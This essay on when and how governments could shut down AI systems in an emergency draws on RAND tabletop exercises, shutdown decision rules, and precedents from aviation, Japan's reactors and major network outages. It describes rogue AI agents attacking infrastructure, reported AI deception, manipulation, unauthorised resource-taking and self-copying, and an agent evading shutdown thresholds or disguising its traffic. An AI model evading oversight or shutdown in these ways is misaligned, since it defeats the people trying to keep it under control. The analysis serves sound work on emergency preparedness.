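Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. The third run had only one official, while the fourth consisted entirely of officials.

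In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

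The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war that called for an assertive response, including moves to stop China from acting in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong first guess could have ruled out the right response.

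They therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and, as a narrow form of shutdown, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised.

Players in every run doubted that the government could shut down robots, vehicles and control systems on a large scale. They wanted to turn off only the riskiest ones, but they didn't know which those were or how officials would coordinate with the manufacturers. When they discussed what infrastructure to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which names whole industries. They also wanted estimates of the economic and social side effects. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. In the second turn they considered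 counterattacks ranging from isolating one data center to using the electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer judged unreliable.

An exercise like this is good at exposing questions that officials can't answer. If experienced people have no usable list of what to unplug, a real committee might well lack one too. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the scenario. Nor can it show whether the players' advice would have worked, because the game ended after the second turn. The players also received confirmation of the attack's source after a week, which made attribution easier than it would be in reality. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was slow to recognise even its own agents. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly, which would help show how much that ability helps.

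### Warnings without a threshold

A committee like this would meet only after someone raised the alarm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, examines how that might happen. Researchers have already seen warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves without help. But Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which signs would give the best warning.

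Detection depends mainly on the developer, which tests the model before release and monitors it afterwards, with little outside checking. The first decision to escalate therefore usually falls to the company. Detection is also harder because the model may behave differently in a test than in use. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. The largest gap they identify is the lack of a clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

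Officials in Europe had the same problem a year later. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers, the players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk. Their government had publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure of their own. An agreed threshold would also help with this political problem, since it would make an awkward warning harder to dismiss.

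Existing severity scales are difficult to turn into shutdown triggers. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), rates the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Level 2 as isolated or sporadic incidents in real use. Its description of Level 4 includes three or more warning signs in a single case, and IST found three in the British case: deception, manipulation and taking resources without permission. If any one item in the description were enough, that case would already belong at Level 4. Analysts can tolerate this ambiguity, but an official with the power to shut down a company's products would need it resolved.

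Another approach is to act on a short list of events without waiting for harm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes alerting other governments immediately if a model's weights escape, its developer loses control of it, or it helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because the time to intervene may be short. A mistaken alert would do much less damage than a mistaken shutdown.

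### When a shutdown pays

The definition of a covered incident in Lieu's bill would tell the Secretary of Homeland Security when an order is legal, but not whether it is wise. A simple rule helps with the second question. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *L* the loss if nobody acts, *r* the share of that loss a shutdown would prevent, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Ordering it pays when

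*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the lowest probability at which the order is worthwhile, *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent could cause $500 billion of damage. Officials can order a broad shutdown of AI services or isolate a few data centers. Isolating the data centers costs much less but prevents less of the damage.

| | Broad shutdown | Isolating a few data centers |
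|---|---|---|
| Cost (*C*) | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of the loss prevented (*r*) | 60% | 30% |
| Lowest probability at which it pays | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Expected gain if *p* is 1% | −$17 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected gain if *p* is 10% | $10 billion | $14 billion |
| Expected gain if *p* is 20% | $40 billion | $29 billion |

At a probability of 10%, either measure is worth taking, but the narrow one is better. The broad shutdown becomes the better choice only when the probability passes about 12.7%. This is the main argument for having graded measures ready, because an official whose only option is a full shutdown has to wait for much stronger evidence.

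The RAND players' concern about attribution affects *r* in the rule. If a foreign military launched the attack with ordinary hacking tools, shutting down AI services would prevent almost none of the damage, so no probability would justify the cost.

Delay also lowers *r*, because the agent does more damage and may copy itself to more places. Suppose *p* is 10% and investigators could find out for certain within a day whether the threat is real. Ordering the broad shutdown immediately has an expected gain of $10 billion. Waiting is better if a shutdown a day later would still prevent more than 24% of the loss, because officials would pay the $20 billion only if the threat turned out to be real. A day's wait might be sensible if the agent stays on known servers, but probably not if it is spreading every hour. Isolating the known data centers could still give investigators some time.

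The rule is only as good as its estimates, and people disagree most about *L*. If the possible loss is $100 trillion, the broad shutdown would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 3,000. Someone who thinks an AI could cause human extinction would put the loss higher and might shut everything down at almost any alarm. A sceptic can fairly reply that the decision then rests on a speculative number. The cost is uncertain too, and part of it would fall on patients and others whose losses are hard to express in dollars.

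### Why most alarms would be false

A monitor's accuracy is a poor guide to *p* when real emergencies are rare. Suppose, again for illustration, that a real emergency happens on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The monitor raises an alarm on 99% of days with an emergency and 1% of days without one.

Over 10,000 days, the monitor would raise about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so any particular alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real, even though most people would call the monitor 99% accurate. A 1% chance is high enough to justify isolating a few data centers but far too low to justify the broad shutdown.

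If independent investigators then checked each alarm, confirming 90% of real ones and mistakenly confirming 5% of false ones, the chance that a confirmed alarm was real would rise to about 15%, enough to make the broad shutdown the better choice. The second check has to be independent because two monitors built on the same AI model might make the same mistake, and the second would then add little.

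False alarms also weaken the response to real ones. In the example, isolating data centers after every alarm would cost about $101 billion over the 10,000 days and prevent about $149 billion of damage. If operators became used to false alarms and responded slowly, so that isolation prevented only 20% of the loss, the benefit would fall to $99 billion, less than the cost.

### Hawaii's missile alert

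On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told the state's residents that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The night shift supervisor had decided to run an unannounced drill, and a warning officer took it for a real attack. The agency had refined the drill over months and held it without notice to make it realistic, according to staff at the US Federal Communications Commission, which investigated the alert.

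The agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert before it went out, so one person's mistake was enough to send a false one, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Requiring confirmation would have added a few seconds, which matter when a missile is minutes away but much less in most AI emergencies.

The false alert went out at 8:07 a.m. Officials received it on their own phones and began to cancel it at 8:10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* found that the agency took 13 minutes to announce the false alarm on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. Nicole McGinnis, an FCC official, told senators that the delay had made the panic worse. She also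 warned that false alerts can weaken public trust in real ones, Radio World reported.

In the decision rule, reversing a shutdown quickly reduces *C* for every false alarm, and most alarms are false. Shutdown planners should therefore prepare the restart order as carefully as the stop order. A restart would take more than a corrected message, though, because customers may have lost work in progress.

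### China's four-day circuit breaker

In January 2016, China's stock exchanges began halting trading automatically, with no human decision. Trading paused for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell by 5%, and stopped for the day if it fell by 7%. The index hit both limits on January 4, the first trading day under the rule, and again on January 7, when trading ended less than half an hour after the market opened. Regulators suspended the mechanism that evening.

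The mechanism worked as designed, but investors could anticipate the limits. Once the index had fallen by 5%, anyone who wanted to sell that day had reason to do so before it reached 7%, and the selling helped push it there. The Chinese regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect" when it suspended the rule. Share prices were already under pressure, so the breaker was probably not the only cause of the falls.

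The gap between the limits probably made the effect stronger. American exchanges pause trading when the S&P 500 index falls by 7% and again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. When trading resumes there after the first pause, the index is still a long way from the next limit.

An automatic trigger for AI could produce a similar rush. If companies knew that a model would go offline when a public risk rating reached a certain level, they might all move their work to fallback systems as the rating approached it, and overload those systems before the shutdown began. A capable agent that knew the threshold could also keep its activity just below it. Keeping the threshold secret would reduce both problems, but it would also make it hard for companies and courts to tell whether officials had applied it fairly.

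### Automatic triggers and human judgment

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the work between machines and people according to the kind of emergency. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, as trading programs can in a market crash. He recommends automatic circuit breakers here, because breaking the connections between the systems ends the problem and operators can soon reset the breakers. In an adversarial loss of control, a system works against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher wants officials to authorise each measure against such a system and keep the measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, since restarting too early could bring the system back.

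The division is sensible in principle but hard to apply at the start of an emergency, when officials would often have to choose a response before they knew which kind of emergency they faced. The RAND players had no way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, so they asked for one.

Gruetzemacher also sorts measures by severity, which is easier to judge early on. Class 0 affects at most a single facility, Class 1 restricts networks or computing more widely, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as the power supply. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much damage. The decision rule supports this view. A reversible stop that does little damage is worthwhile even when most alarms are false, so a machine can order it, but a national shutdown requires a higher probability of a real emergency than any single monitor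 is likely to establish.

Some emergencies, however, will move too fast for people to decide in time. One compromise is to let people decide but make stopping the default, as OpenAI does with its 30-minute rule for its own research, where a mistaken pause does little harm.

Gruetzemacher goes much further, suggesting that the people who control the infrastructure may need protocols for carrying out a Class 2 shutdown without an order if officials can't reach them. This would allow a shutdown even if an AI system had cut off communications to prevent one. But storms, software faults and ordinary cyberattacks cut off communications far more often than an AI takeover would. Unless the protocols also required other strong evidence of a takeover, nearly every shutdown they caused would be a mistake.

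## Grounded aircraft and Japan's idle reactors as precedents

No government has shut down AI across a society, so evidence about mass shutdowns has to come from older technologies. The United States cleared its airspace in one morning in 2001. Aviation regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors in the 14 months after the Fukushima accident of 2011. All three shutdowns worked, but they depended on conditions that are mostly missing for AI, and restarting took much longer than stopping.

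### September 11, 2001

By 9:03 a.m. on September 11, 2001, two hijacked airliners had hit the World Trade Center. At 9:06, someone at the Federal Aviation Administration's New York control center stopped all take-offs in that center's airspace. When AIN, an aviation trade publication, reconstructed the events that autumn, the FAA had not identified who gave the order. The agency extended the ban on take-offs to the whole country at about 9:25. A third airliner struck the Pentagon at 9:37, and the FAA's command center learned of it from news reports at 9:42. The command center's national operations manager, Ben Sliney, then ordered controllers to tell every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

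The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the government, credits Sliney with that order. Norman Mineta, the transportation secretary, testified at the commission's *Public Hearing* (2003) that he gave the final order at about 9:45. Both men may have reached the same decision within minutes of each other. Mineta reasoned that one crash is an accident, two are a pattern and three are "a program", a trigger that nobody had written down beforehand.

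The FAA already controlled the national airspace, so it needed no new law to ground aircraft. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001) describes SCATANA, a 1971 procedure for grounding civil aircraft in a defense emergency. Officials followed much of it in 2001 without invoking it, and were probably unaware that it existed. The government had also grounded civil aircraft for between five and 12 hours in three military exercises between 1960 and 1962. The largest, in October 1961, cancelled 2,900 airline flights and affected 125,000 passengers, though airports and airlines had more than two months' notice. Mineta nevertheless agreed with the Commission that he had to improvise in 2001.

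Improvisation worked because the order asked people to do their ordinary jobs faster, and controllers land aircraft every day. About 4,500 aircraft were in the air, and the country had 460 airports with control towers, so each needed to take about ten on average. According to *ATC on 9/11* (2021), a collection of memories from the controllers' union, NATCA, 700 aircraft landed in the first four minutes and 2,800 in the first hour. Buffalo's airport ran out of places to park aircraft and closed a runway. Controllers diverted 120 inbound overseas flights to Canada, and the others turned back.

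*Shutting Down the Sky*, a National Archives article (Dwyre, 2021), puts the last commercial and private landings at 12:16 p.m., while AIN puts the last airliner landing in the continental United States at 2:07 p.m. Mineta's recollection that the sky was empty shortly after noon fits the earlier time. Even without an order to land, a ban on takeoffs would have largely cleared the sky, because aircraft have to land when their fuel runs low.

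The airspace stayed closed to ordinary flights for about two days. Medical, military, firefighting and police flights continued. The FAA decided on exemptions together with the Defense and State Departments, the Secret Service and the FBI, according to a Commission footnote quoted by Snopes. On September 12, airlines could move empty aircraft and crews into position. Mineta reopened the system at 11 a.m. on September 13, but warned that it "cannot be brought back up instantly", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2001). Airports had to pass an 11-point security check before airliners could use them. Fewer than 100 had passed that morning, and at least 200 had by mid-afternoon. PBS's *Airspace Reopened on Case-by-Case Basis* (2001) lists a ban on all knives among the new measures.

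Flights resumed unevenly. Northwest Airlines stopped flying again that evening after security scares. The FAA allowed crop dusters back on September 14, grounded them two days later because of reports that attackers might use them to spread chemicals, and released them again on September 18. A week after the attacks, only 60% of commercial flights had returned. Midway Airlines, already in bankruptcy, closed permanently and laid off its last 1,700 workers, while Continental and US Airways announced 23,000 job cuts between them. The House took up a $15 billion rescue for the airlines. Passengers' fear and new security delays probably caused most of the airlines' losses, since two days without flights would not have done this much damage on their own.

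### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people in total. In both, flight-control software relying on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its own Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and on March 11, 2019, China's regulator became the first to ground the model nationwide. Some 40 countries had barred it by the time Canada did so on March 13, according to Miller and Gillies (2019) of the Associated Press. The United States followed a few hours later. Until then, the FAA had maintained that it had no data showing the aircraft was unsafe, and Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called the decision a retreat from the agency's earlier public assurances.

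The FAA reversed its position and grounded the 737 MAX when investigators found evidence in the Ethiopian wreckage about how the aircraft was configured just after take-off, and better satellite data became available on its flight path. An unofficial copy of the order, *FAA emergency order grounding 737 MAX planes*, gives the reason as "the possibility of a shared cause" for the two crashes. The other regulators had acted on roughly that possibility two days earlier, without the evidence. Their choice looks better under the decision rule for shutdowns, in which a measure that does little harm is worthwhile even when the probability of danger is low. Airlines worldwide had 393 of these aircraft, less than 2% of the world's airliners, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding*. Grounding them too early would mainly have led to some cancelled flights, while waiting for proof risked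 another crash.

The FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) barred American airlines from operating two named models anywhere and barred everyone from operating them in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could fly to their next planned landing but could not take off again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that about three dozen were flying when President Trump announced the decision. The FAA did not have to visit hangars to enforce the order, because an airline that disobeyed would have had to name the banned model in a flight plan filed with the FAA, and could have lost its right to operate.

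The FAA ended the 20-month US grounding of the 737 MAX on November 18, 2020, after reviewing and certifying changes to the flight-control system. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective work on each aircraft before it flew again, and airlines had to complete new pilot training and maintenance. Regulators elsewhere decided separately, with Europe's approving the aircraft in January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it in January 2023.

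In January 2020, ten months into the grounding, Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion, mainly from compensating airlines and slowing production. That figure includes costs Boeing would have faced in some form even without the grounding, because it had sold a defective aircraft, and it excludes losses that airlines bore themselves.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Before the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied about 30% of its electricity, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2023* (2023). Japanese law required every reactor to stop for inspection about every 13 months. After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, the government required new safety tests before a reactor could restart, and governors and mayors near the plants withheld the consent that utilities customarily sought. Each reactor therefore ran until its next inspection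 and then stayed off, without a single order to shut them all down.

By early 2012 only four of Japan's remaining 50 reactors were running, according to World Nuclear News' *Trade figures reveal cost of Japan's nuclear shutdown*, and the last one stopped that May. The licensing system was in effect a dead-man switch, because a reactor could run for only 13 months before it needed renewed permission. Nobody had to decide to halt the fleet, which may have made the halt politically easier, but the process was far too slow for an emergency. When Prime Minister Naoto Kan wanted the Hamaoka plant, which stands in a dangerous earthquake zone, shut down in May 2011, he had no legal power to order it and had to ask the company, which complied.

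Existing gas, oil and coal power stations replaced most of the lost electricity. Gas rose from 26% of generation in 2010 to more than 40% by 2013, according to Enerdata, an energy research company. These plants were running at full capacity, according to a government report described by The Japan Times (2014).

The country also used less electricity. Tokyo's utility imposed rolling blackouts in the first weeks after the earthquake. That summer the government ordered large customers around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak demand by 15%, and it asked households to do the same. Carmakers moved their weekend to Thursday and Friday so their factories ran when other businesses were closed. In July 2012 two reactors at Ohi restarted to help western Japan through the summer. They stopped for inspection in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years.

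People still disagree about what the halt cost. The government estimated that extra fuel cost 3.6 trillion yen, about $35 billion, in the year to March 2014. Japan Renewable Energy Foundation's *Is the Shutdown of Nuclear Reactors Really Costing 3.6 Trillion Yen?* (2014) made two corrections to this estimate. The table shows them, with a rough cost per person based on Japan's population of 127 million.

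| Estimate for the year to March 2014 | Extra fuel cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Government estimate | 3.6 trillion yen | 28,000 yen |
| After subtracting electricity that people saved | 2.4 trillion yen | 19,000 yen |
| After also removing the rise in fuel prices | 1.6 trillion yen | 13,000 yen |

The foundation promotes renewable energy and the government wanted the reactors back, so each had a reason to prefer its own figure. The correction for savings seems right, since electricity that nobody used required no imported fuel. But the fuel bill leaves out the burden that saving electricity put on factories that changed their shifts and households that went without cooling.

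The correction for prices is harder to judge. World Nuclear News' *Japan still counting Fukushima energy cost* reports that Japan's bill for liquefied natural gas rose by 17.5% in 2013 while the volume rose by only 0.2%, because the yen had weakened. The reactors didn't cause that price increase, but a country that has given up its alternatives to imported fuel suffers more when its currency falls. The government kept its method and estimated a cost of 3.4 trillion yen for the following year. Wakeyama (2015), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Government's Fuel Cost Estimate (2015)*, complained that the gap between the estimates and reality was growing.

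Fifteen reactors had restarted by 2026, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). Utilities had permanently retired 21 by 2023. Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, was the latest to restart, after nearly 14 years idle. The governor approved the restart only after the national government had agreed to pay for evacuation routes and TEPCO, the plant's owner, had promised 100 billion yen for local businesses and jobs, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025).

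### What made the halts possible

| Condition | September 11 | 737 MAX | Japan's reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the units | Flight plans and radar | National aircraft registers and airline fleet lists | 54 reactors at fixed, known power stations |
| Licensed operators | Pilots and airlines | Airlines | A few utilities |
| Authority | One agency, the FAA | Each country's regulator, acting alone | Inspectors, ministers and local leaders, any of whom could delay a restart |
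| Spare capacity | Roads, trains and buses for two days | Other aircraft | Idle and underused fossil-fuel plants, plus savings |
| Public acceptance | Near universal after the attacks | High after two crashes | High at first, divided later |

AI fits some of these columns much better than others. A leading model that runs only on its developer's servers resembles the 737 MAX. The developer knows where it runs, and a government could send that one company an order naming the model. Customers could switch to a competing model, as airlines moved passengers to other aircraft. A halt to all AI services would be closer to the September 11 grounding. A model with published weights resembles none of the three precedents.

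#### Registers

The order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX could be brief because everyone knew which aircraft it meant. Nobody keeps a list of all running AI models, and even a single company's list can be incomplete, as OpenAI found when it overlooked a checkpoint in July 2026.

On September 11, the FAA's estimates of the aircraft in the air ranged from about 4,300 to 4,873, and the highest left out pilots who were flying by sight without a filed plan. The halt worked anyway because controllers could see on radar which aircraft had not landed. Officials trying to stop AI have no equivalent, because one program's computing looks much like another's from outside a building. Tracking chips, as Barnett and colleagues propose, would show officials where AI systems could run but not which ones are running. AI systems can also be copied. Aircraft can't, so a count made in the morning could only go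 down during the day.

#### Operators and spare capacity

Pilots and utilities hold licences they don't want to lose, and they know whose orders to follow. Even so, a few pilots ignored the grounding order that week, with fighters overhead. Two F-16s forced down a small Cessna over West Virginia on September 12, and some private operators used fake call signs to get into the air. A similar order to everyone who runs AI software would surely fail to stop many more people, most of whom hold no licence.

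Spare capacity is the condition that depends most on choices made beforehand. After the airspace closed, Amtrak carried nearly twice its usual number of passengers and then added 30% more seats. Most journeys could wait. Many AI tasks could also wait two days, but a hospital's or a utility's might not, and these could be exempted, as medical flights were. Exemptions are riskier for AI, because an exempt model could be running the agent that officials wanted to stop, whereas someone would notice if hijackers were using an exempt air ambulance for their next attack.

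Japan managed for longer without its reactors because its older power plants still existed. A firm that has replaced a department or an old software system with an AI agent may have nothing comparable to turn back on.

#### Authority and public acceptance

More than 40 governments grounded the 737 MAX without a treaty or a joint decision, because each controlled its own airspace. Regulators that grounded it early protected their own citizens and put pressure on the FAA. A government can likewise ban an AI service from its own market, but a model hosted abroad would keep running, and an agent there could still attack the country's networks. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so only those two governments could stop most of the leading models at their source. In the United States, Congress has not yet settled who could order a shutdown.

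People accepted all three halts after a visible disaster, but the 2026 break-ins by AI agents killed nobody. The FAA's grounding of the Boeing 787 in 2013 is somewhat encouraging, because it followed a series of battery fires in which no one died. By then, however, regulators had spent decades earning a reputation for grounding aircraft only with good reason, and no AI authority has had time to do that.

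#### No opponent

The largest difference is that aircraft and reactors do not resist being stopped. The 737 MAX's software overrode its pilots in flight, but it could not persuade an airline not to ground the plane or move itself to another aircraft.

September 11 did involve adversaries, but the order to land had no effect on them. As far as anyone knows, every aircraft that obeyed it was harmless. The hijackers had turned off the transponders that identify an aircraft to controllers, and they ignored the radio. When Sliney gave the order, one hijacked airliner, United 93, was still flying towards Washington. It crashed at 10:03 after its passengers fought back.

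Clearing the sky still helped the defenders. Mineta wanted the airspace free for military use, and once ordinary traffic had landed, any aircraft still flying would have stood out. That morning, officials had followed several false reports of hijackings, including one about a Delta flight that landed safely in Cleveland. Halting ordinary AI services in an emergency might similarly make a rogue agent's traffic and computing easier to find. The benefit would be smaller, because networks carry a great deal of automated traffic unrelated to AI, and the agent could disguise its activity as that traffic.

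Nobody knows whether the closure prevented further attacks. John Carr, who led the controllers' union at the time, is convinced that it did. Mineta told the Commission that the evidence was "speculative at best". An official who halted AI in time would probably face the same doubt afterwards, and might find the next halt harder to justify.

### Why restarting took longer than stopping

A suspicion was enough to ground the MAX, but the FAA needed 20 months of engineering review before it let the aircraft fly again. Stopping was also easier than restarting in Japan, where a missing approval could keep a reactor off but several bodies had to agree to a restart. Some of the delay went to learning what had gone wrong, and some came from having no rules for a return to operation. Japan created its new nuclear regulator in September 2012 and published the new standards in July 2013, 14 months after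 the last reactor had stopped. The first restart under those standards came in August 2015.

The FAA reopened U.S. airspace in 2001 without knowing whether the danger had passed. It used a checklist that airports could meet within hours and let categories of flight resume one at a time, so it could ground a single category again, as it did with crop dusters. This approach suits AI better than waiting for certainty. Officials could first restore approved models for essential services, then models without tools, and finally agents with network access. They would have to write down this order beforehand, because during a crisis companies would argue that their own services were essential.

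Long halts are also harder to reverse because equipment and skills decay. CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant* (2026) reports that TEPCO spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen on safety upgrades at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and that half of unit 6's workers had never worked at an operating plant. Alarms interrupted the restart in January and March before commercial operation began on April 16. UA.News' *TEPCO opóźnia restart reaktora w największej elektrowni jądrowej*, a Polish-language report, says the next reactor there was due back in August 2029, but TEPCO expected a further delay after finding in the autumn of 2026 that a concrete structure might not be strong enough.

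Model weights don't deteriorate in storage, and a developer could probably reload a model within minutes. Customers might return more slowly, since a business that has spent months on another system has little reason to switch back. A model withdrawn for 20 months would also be obsolete by the time it was approved, so a long halt of one model would in practice be permanent.

Owners of idle equipment also have a strong motive to exaggerate how safe it is. A dormant nuclear plant costs tens of millions of dollars a year to maintain, according to a commentator quoted in The Week's *Fifteen years after Fukushima, is Japan right to restart its reactors?* (2026). Chubu Electric falsified earthquake data while seeking permission to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, and Japan's regulator found that the company then tried to cover up the evidence. In September 2026 its president and chairman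 resigned and it withdrew the application. An AI developer losing customers every day would be under greater pressure, so someone else should check that a halted system is safe to restart. When OpenAI resumed training in October, the outside reviewers who had found flaws in its safeguards earlier that year had not verified the fixes.

Checking a fix to an AI system might also be harder than the FAA's job was with the MAX. Engineers could trace the MAX crashes to particular software, rewrite it and test the result. If a model has deceived its operators, its developer may be unable to find the cause in the weights, and may be able to show only that the model no longer deceives anyone in tests. Lieu's bill doesn't specify what a company would have to prove to have a shutdown order lifted.

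## When the tools needed for a shutdown depend on what is shut down

Air traffic controllers could clear American airspace on September 11 because their radar and radios kept working while the aircraft landed. But if people use AI to find copies of a model, run the network or watch for attacks, an order to shut down AI could disable those tools before the shutdown is complete. This is a circular dependence, in which the tool for controlling or repairing a system works only while that system does. Facebook, the Canadian phone company Rogers and the security company CrowdStrike have each caused a large outage that also disabled the means of repair.

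### Facebook's lost network

On October 4, 2021, Facebook engineers ran a routine maintenance command to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centers. The command disconnected all of the data centers from one another. An auditing tool should have blocked it but had a bug, according to Facebook (2021).

A sensible safety rule then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that translate its web addresses into numerical ones. If a site can't reach a data center, it withdraws its routes from the internet, because its own connection is probably faulty. This works well when one site fails, but that day no site could reach a data center, so they all withdrew their routes at once and nobody outside could find Facebook. Chips with a dead-man switch, which stop working unless they keep receiving a signal, could also all shut down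 at once if the source of the signal failed.

Facebook's engineers couldn't log in to fix the problem because the normal connection and the backup were both down. Many of their repair tools had also stopped working because they relied on the same address servers. Facebook had to send people to the data centers. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that engineers could not get into the buildings, but Facebook says that strict security slowed their entry and that the routers were hard to modify even for someone standing next to them. The outage lasted about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*).

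Once the backbone was working, Facebook restored its services gradually. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and raising it again suddenly could have damaged anything from electrical systems to stored data. Operators of large AI data centers would need to take similar care after a shutdown.

### Rogers and the engineers without phones

Early on July 8, 2022, Rogers staff deleted a filter from some of the company's routers. The filter had limited how much routing information reached the core routers, which carried both mobile and home internet traffic. Without it, the core routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review that the Canadian regulator commissioned. The outage lasted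 26 hours.

Finding the cause took about 14 of those hours. Rogers had made several changes that night and didn't know which one to reverse. Engineers managed the routers over a network that depended on the failed core, so they couldn't read the error logs remotely, and Rogers sent staff to the sites. Many of the staff relied on Rogers phones and internet service and struggled to talk to one another, so the company had to send out SIM cards from its competitors.

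At 6 a.m. Rogers' chief technology officer warned his counterparts at two rival companies about possible cyberattacks, but the cause was a mistake by his own staff. In an AI emergency, officials whose diagnostic tools were down could easily make the opposite error and mistake an attack for an ordinary fault.

The failure also cut many customers off from emergency services. Xona Partners explains that Rogers' radio masts were still working, so most phones stayed connected to them and did not switch to another company's network to call 9-1-1. Rogers took nearly four hours to tell the companies that run the 9-1-1 network about the failure. Emergency alerts also didn't reach its mobile customers.

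The phones' behaviour is a warning for anyone designing a fallback for AI. Software that switches to a backup only when it loses its connection might never switch if the AI service still accepts requests but can't answer them, so it should switch when tasks stop being completed.

### CrowdStrike's repairs by hand

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows so that it can catch attacks early. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out new detection instructions that required the software to check 21 pieces of information. The software had only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the computer. Earlier tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so they never exposed the fault, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

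Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. CrowdStrike's software loads early in the start-up process, so an affected computer could crash again before an administrator could reach it over the network. The repair involved starting a machine in safe mode (a minimal version of Windows) and deleting the faulty file, according to GeekWire.

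If every repair had taken 15 minutes, the total would have been about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time work. Microsoft published scripts that would have shortened some repairs. About 99% of the machines were back online after ten days.

An AI stop tool installed on millions of computers could crash them, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in July 2024. CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small group of machines first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. An emergency stop can't wait for that, so its makers would have to test the command in stages beforehand, on the same kinds of machines it would have to stop.

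### Starting a grid from nothing

Electricity companies have long planned for circular dependence. Most large power plants need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, and they normally take it from the grid. Because the grid cannot supply it after a total blackout, operators keep some black-start plants, which can start without outside power. A hydroelectric plant with a small diesel generator or a battery can do this because it needs little electricity to open its gates.

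In a black start, the first plant energises a power line to a larger plant, which uses the electricity to start. Operators connect customers in small blocks to keep demand matched to supply. This creates a small working grid called an "island". Operators join islands when their frequencies match.

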